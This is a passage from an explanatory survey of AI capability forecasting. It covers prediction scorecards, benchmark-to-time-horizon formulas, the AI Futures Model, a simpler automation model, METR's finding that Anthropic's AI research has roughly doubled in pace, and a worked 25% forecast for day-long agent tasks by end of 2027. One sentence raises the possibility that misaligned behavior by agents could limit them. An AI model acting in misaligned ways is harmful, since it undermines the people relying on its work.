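The predictions people remember are also a selective sample. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) sets out to record the loudest predictions. By August, only one of its five settled forecasts, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The four misses include the claim that agents would join the workforce in 2025, although Sam Altman of OpenAI had written only that this "may" happen. Loud predictions are usually extreme, so we should expect them to fail often, and we can learn little about careful forecasters from these results.

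The State of AI Report, published yearly, grades all its own predictions. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Grading every prediction makes the record more complete, but the same people choose the questions and grade the answers. Without stated probabilities, the 48% hit rate can't be called good or bad, because it would be poor for near-certain predictions and excellent for unlikely ones.

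*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. As of mid-2026, it counts three major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as wrong, which was that freely available models would fade. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

### Why sixteen results are fewer than they look

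Eleven of the sixteen panel forecasts in the first two rows of the table were too low. This is weaker evidence of a bias than it would be if the forecasts were independent, because six of the ten early ones concern just two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and language models improved on both for much the same reasons.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. If n results each have correlation ρ with one another, their average carries about as much information as

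n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With 16 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, that comes to 1.9. The panels underestimated progress in language models, perhaps twice. Whether they'd do so again, after several years of being told about it, is a different matter.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If the tournament's four AI outcomes were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities would make the results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That would be enough to settle which group to trust on AI. If all four results came from a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 2.5, which is the experts' average probability divided by the superforecasters'. That still favors the experts, but no more than one mildly informative observation would.

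Judging calibration takes even more data. If Cotra is well calibrated, ranges like her 15 to 40 hours should contain the outcome 60% of the time. Distinguishing her from a forecaster whose ranges contain it only 40% of the time, by a margin of two standard errors, would take about 24 independent outcomes. Yearly forecasts of METR's time horizon would produce that many by 2049, assuming each year's result was independent of the last.

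## Combining the signals into one forecast

Yearly results come too slowly to show whose judgment to trust, so some forecasters build explicit models whose assumptions others can at least inspect and change. A model has to convert benchmark scores, time horizons and records of real work into one unit, usually hours of human work, before it can combine them.

### From benchmark scores to hours

METR needs at least a week or two to measure a model's time horizon, while developers often publish benchmark scores on the day of release. Ho and colleagues therefore built a formula that converts capability, on the scale they had made by joining many benchmarks, into a time horizon. They took the models METR had also tested, picked about 60% of them at random, and fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon. They used the other 40% as a check. If C is a model's capability,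 the line is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5's capability score of 2.65 corresponds to a time horizon of 181 minutes, which is between METR's two estimates of 137 and 214 minutes. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 4.5 points on the ECI.

The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). If we assume that horizons typically differ from the average by a factor of five, the formula's estimates would still typically be off by a factor of about 1.9. Most single benchmarks did worse. The median R² was 0.62 among the 18 with enough data, and SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average would have. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

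The formula has been less accurate for models released since. It gives 57 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at 169 ECI points, and 124 hours for Claude Fable 5.2, at 174. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, so its estimates are now two to five times too high. METR's harder tasks and Epoch's refitting of the index may explain part of the gap. Even so, a forecaster should check the formula against a recent measurement before using it on new models.

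### Two horizons predicted before METR measured them

In February 2026 one forecaster used a similar method to predict the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had just come out. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the ECI data, recalculated every model's capability from ten hard or agent-based benchmarks, and fitted a line to eight models METR had already measured, giving stronger models more weight.

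The two new models had only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. But Opus had also done extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, which the fit treated as the hardest test, so its predicted horizon came out far above that of Codex. The forecaster suspected that both developers had published their most flattering scores, and moved the two predictions closer together. These are the results in hours:

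| Model | Average guess of the forecaster's followers | Forecaster's adjusted guess | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 12.0 (first published as 14.5) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.7 | 8.25 | 6.5 |

The adjusted guesses were too low by a factor of 1.4 for Opus and too high by a factor of 1.3 for Codex, which is good for a method that takes so little work. The followers ranked the two models in the wrong order. However, the confidence interval for Opus was so wide that we can't really use METR's measurement to tell a good prediction from a mediocre one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated by then.

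The prediction was also fragile, since one new model's scores changed the estimates for two others. When Google published scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro a few days later, the forecaster refitted the forecasting model. The refit lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and moved Codex slightly ahead of Opus, which turned out to be the wrong order.

METR's 80% horizons for the two models were much shorter, at 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus and 47 minutes for Codex. Opus's 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon, compared with five or six times for GPT-5. A writer in the *METR Time Horizons* thread found this odd because the two horizons had historically moved together. If the gap between them really has widened, a forecast based on 50% horizons will be too optimistic about reliability.

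### The AI Futures Model

The best-known model that combines such signals comes from the AI Futures Project. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading developer would dismiss all its human programmers to keep. The forecasters enter projections of computing power and research staff, and the model calculates how these raise effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. Higher effective compute lets AI do more of the coding, which speeds up research and raises effective compute further. The forecasters run the model many times with different inputs to produce a range of dates.

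The original version used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project member Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Together with a shorter doubling time, this moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. His co-author Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland attributes much of their remaining disagreement to intuition about how far progress in coding agents will extend.

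In the summer, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The forecasters trust this method most and assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI provides no speedup.

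For the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a required uplift of 20. The doubling applies to the amount of uplift above 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. Starting from 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value for current uplift, adds almost two years.

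All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs to all three and ran them through the same model. The group tried not to look at results while choosing the inputs, but acknowledges that its existing views may have biased its choices. A reader also objected that speeding up programmers, however much, doesn't show that AI can work without them, which is a serious problem for a forecast of unaided work. One of the group's members raises the related possibility that poor judgment or misaligned behavior, rather than a lack of technical skill, will hold agents back.

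### A model with eight inputs

METR researcher Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, was too complicated and too sensitive to the time horizon. One parameter controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, and changing it could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters and no time horizon. Its two equations are

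f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, S the efficiency of the software, C computing power, L the number of human researchers, and E the effective compute at which f is 50%. In the first equation, f follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. In the second, people work only on the tasks AI can't do, so their effort on each of those tasks rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 if AI can do half the tasks. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and computing contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

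Kwa estimated that in January 2026 f was between 25% and 50% and software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. With computing power growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029, the median date for 99% automation was 2032. He described his inputs as basically educated guesses.

Two inputs mattered most, β and v. v determines how quickly higher capability turns into automated work. Across Kwa's range for v, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between about a thousand and 240 million times more effective compute, or 2.7 to 7.5 years at his starting growth rates. Forecasts about agents have the same kind of uncertainty, because nobody knows how much an agent must improve on tests to do a given amount more real work.

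By July, Kwa had evidence that one of the inputs should be raised. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. That is above his January range, though six months had passed. The calculation assumes that the added code is as good and as concise as the old code, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

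### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these projections depend on whether AI research itself is speeding up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR investigated this at Anthropic from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

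The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Scores on it grew 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

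A one-time jump can also look like faster growth. *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived. With the jump included, progress afterward was about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before, a smaller acceleration than without it. Epoch AI had found both a jump and a faster trend when reasoning models appeared. The difference matters because a jump adds to a forecast only once, while a faster trend keeps adding to it.

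METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident faster growth in training computation is not the cause. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted that analysis too. The finding still deserves some weight because METR took no payment and, Mowshowitz reports, its team had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt, who is outside METR, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

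In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much research labor must have sped up if the pace of AI progress has doubled. Better software is only one source of progress, so it must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labor and computing matter equally in finding improvements, labor must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find, so she guesses that the speedup in labor is now about tenfold.

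If coding uplift were also ten, Kokotajlo's method would have it reach 20 in about five months instead of 21 months. An uncertain starting value can therefore change the forecast a lot. The five-month result isn't a forecast to rely on, because Cotra's figure covers all research work at one company and depends heavily on her assumptions.

A forecaster also has to avoid counting the acceleration twice. METR's 3.6-month doubling time comes from models that AI may already have helped to build. Halving it because research now goes twice as fast would apply the same speedup again. Only further acceleration would justify a shorter doubling time. Since METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, it provides little evidence about whether agents are catching up on other kinds of work.

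### A forecast for the end of 2027

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that, by the end of 2027, an agent will succeed without help on 80% of delegated tasks that take a person one working day. A workable resolution rule would be:

- An organization or outside evaluator draws at least 300 tasks at random from work that staff delegated to agents, and announces the test before running it.
- Someone who knows the work estimates, before the agent starts, that each task would take an experienced employee 6 to 10 hours.
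- Reviewers who haven't seen the agent's result remove tasks that no colleague with the same access could have done.
- The agent, using a model released by 31 December 2027, gets no human help after the first instruction.
- A task counts as a success if a reviewer accepts the result without changes. The answer is yes if the success rate is at least 80%.
- If nobody publishes a qualifying test by 31 March 2028, the question is void.

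The forecast starts from the 80% horizon of the best public models in November 2026. METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 5 hours if success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, and 2.6 hours if it falls as it did for Opus 4.6. The forecast uses 5 hours, partly because METR had already measured an 80% horizon of about 3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May.

There are 13.4 months from METR's update to the deadline. The three growth rates below are assumptions:

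- **Low:** the horizon doubles every 7 months, as in METR's original trend, and reaches 19 hours.
- **Middle:** it doubles every 4 months, slightly slower than METR's latest rate, and reaches 51 hours.
- **High:** the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 15% less time than the one before, so the horizon reaches 160 hours.

The forecaster then divides by the gap between benchmarks and work. The October success rates in OpenAI's records imply an 80% horizon of 34 minutes if 15% of the delegated tasks were impossible (an assumption). Five hours is about nine times as long. The forecast therefore uses nine as the middle value for the gap, with three and 27 as the ends of the range, all assumptions. This gives the following 80% horizons on delegated work at the end of 2027:

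| Growth | Gap of 3 | Gap of 9 | Gap of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 hours | 2 hours | 42 minutes |
| Middle | 17 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| High | 53 hours | 18 hours | 6 hours |

Three of the nine combinations reach eight hours. Suppose the low, middle and high growth rates have probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%, and gaps of 3, 9 and 27 have probabilities of 20%, 45% and 35%. If growth and the gap are independent, those three combinations have a total probability of 25%. The probabilities assigned to each rate and gap are assumptions too, as is independence.

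The grid is crude because it counts 6 hours as a certain failure and 17 as a certain success. A smooth bell curve with the same average and spread gives 32%, and starting from 2.6 hours instead of 5 lowers that to 15%. The 25% forecast lies between these two results, so it is reasonable for this method.

### Which assumption matters most

With the middle values throughout, the agent reaches the milestone in March 2028, just too late. Changing one assumption at a time moves that date as follows (all the ranges are assumptions):

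| Assumption | Favorable value | Unfavorable value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon | 8 hours: December 2027 | 2.6 hours: June 2028 | 7 months |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months: January 2028 | 7 months: February 2029 | 13 months |
| Change in growth | Each doubling 15% shorter: December 2027 | Each doubling 15% longer: June 2028 | 7 months |
| Gap between tests and work | 3: August 2027 | 27: September 2028 | 13 months |

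The forecast depends most on the doubling time and the gap. Whether growth speeds up has less effect, because the milestone is fewer than four doublings away. Kokotajlo's one-year requirement for an Automated Coder, about 2,000 working hours, is 8.6 doublings away. It would be 20 months away if each doubling took 15% less time than the one before, and 63 months away if each took 15% more. Whether growth speeds up or slows down is therefore central to arguments about the AI Futures Model, but not to a forecast for next year.

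The gap is the harder of the two to estimate because it varies so much with the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expected 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. A company that delegates mostly such tasks could reach the milestone long before one that delegates a mixture of work.

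### A second route to the same milestone

The forecaster can also extrapolate OpenAI's success rates without using benchmarks. On tasks of four to eight hours, the unaided success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, which multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 in seven months. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the success rate will reach 80% around September 2027.

The forecaster got a date of 2034 by extrapolating the 80% horizon from the same records. The two results differ so much because most of the improvement from March to October was on longer tasks. The 80% horizon falls among tasks that take well under an hour, for which no success rates are available, so its slow growth comes mostly from the fitted curve. The September date relies on figures that OpenAI reported, but on only two months of them, and those records have known weaknesses, such as changes in what researchers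 delegate.

If we assume that this route gives a probability of 50% and deserves a quarter of the weight, with the benchmark route getting the rest, the combined figure is 0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 50%, or 31%. It should be somewhat lower to allow for unnoticed errors in the method. Lifland makes a similar allowance with his own model's output. Developers may also slow down on purpose. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no such slowdown, but this forecast has to allow for one. Subtracting six points for unnoticed errors and a possible slowdown, which is also an assumption, leaves 25%.

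### What should change the forecast by June 2027

A forecast of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. The forecaster multiplies these by the likelihood ratio of each new observation, as Bayes' rule requires. All the probabilities in this table are assumptions:

| Observation by June 2027 | Probability if the milestone will be reached | Probability if it won't | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
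| OpenAI reports over 60% unaided success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 60% | 20% | 3 | 50% |
| OpenAI reports under 45% on those tasks | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 8% |
| METR measures a 50% horizon over 100 hours on its November tasks | 40% | 20% | 2 | 40% |
| METR's best measurement on those tasks is under 50 hours | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 10% |
| A model meets Epoch AI's employee standard in most categories of Epoch's own work | 30% | 10% | 3 | 50% |

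The thresholds assume that current trends continue. OpenAI's figure should be a little over 60% by April if the odds of success keep growing at the same rate, and METR's 50% horizon should be about 80 hours in late May if it doubles every four months. A METR result between 50 and 100 hours would not change the forecast. Epoch's measurement would be as informative as OpenAI's best result because employees judge the work by the standard they apply to colleagues, which is close to the resolution rule.

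The forecaster can't simply multiply these ratios when one new model may have produced several of the results. Once OpenAI has reported over 60%, the forecaster might give a METR result over 100 hours a ratio of only 1.3 (an assumption), raising the forecast from 50% to 57% rather than 67%.
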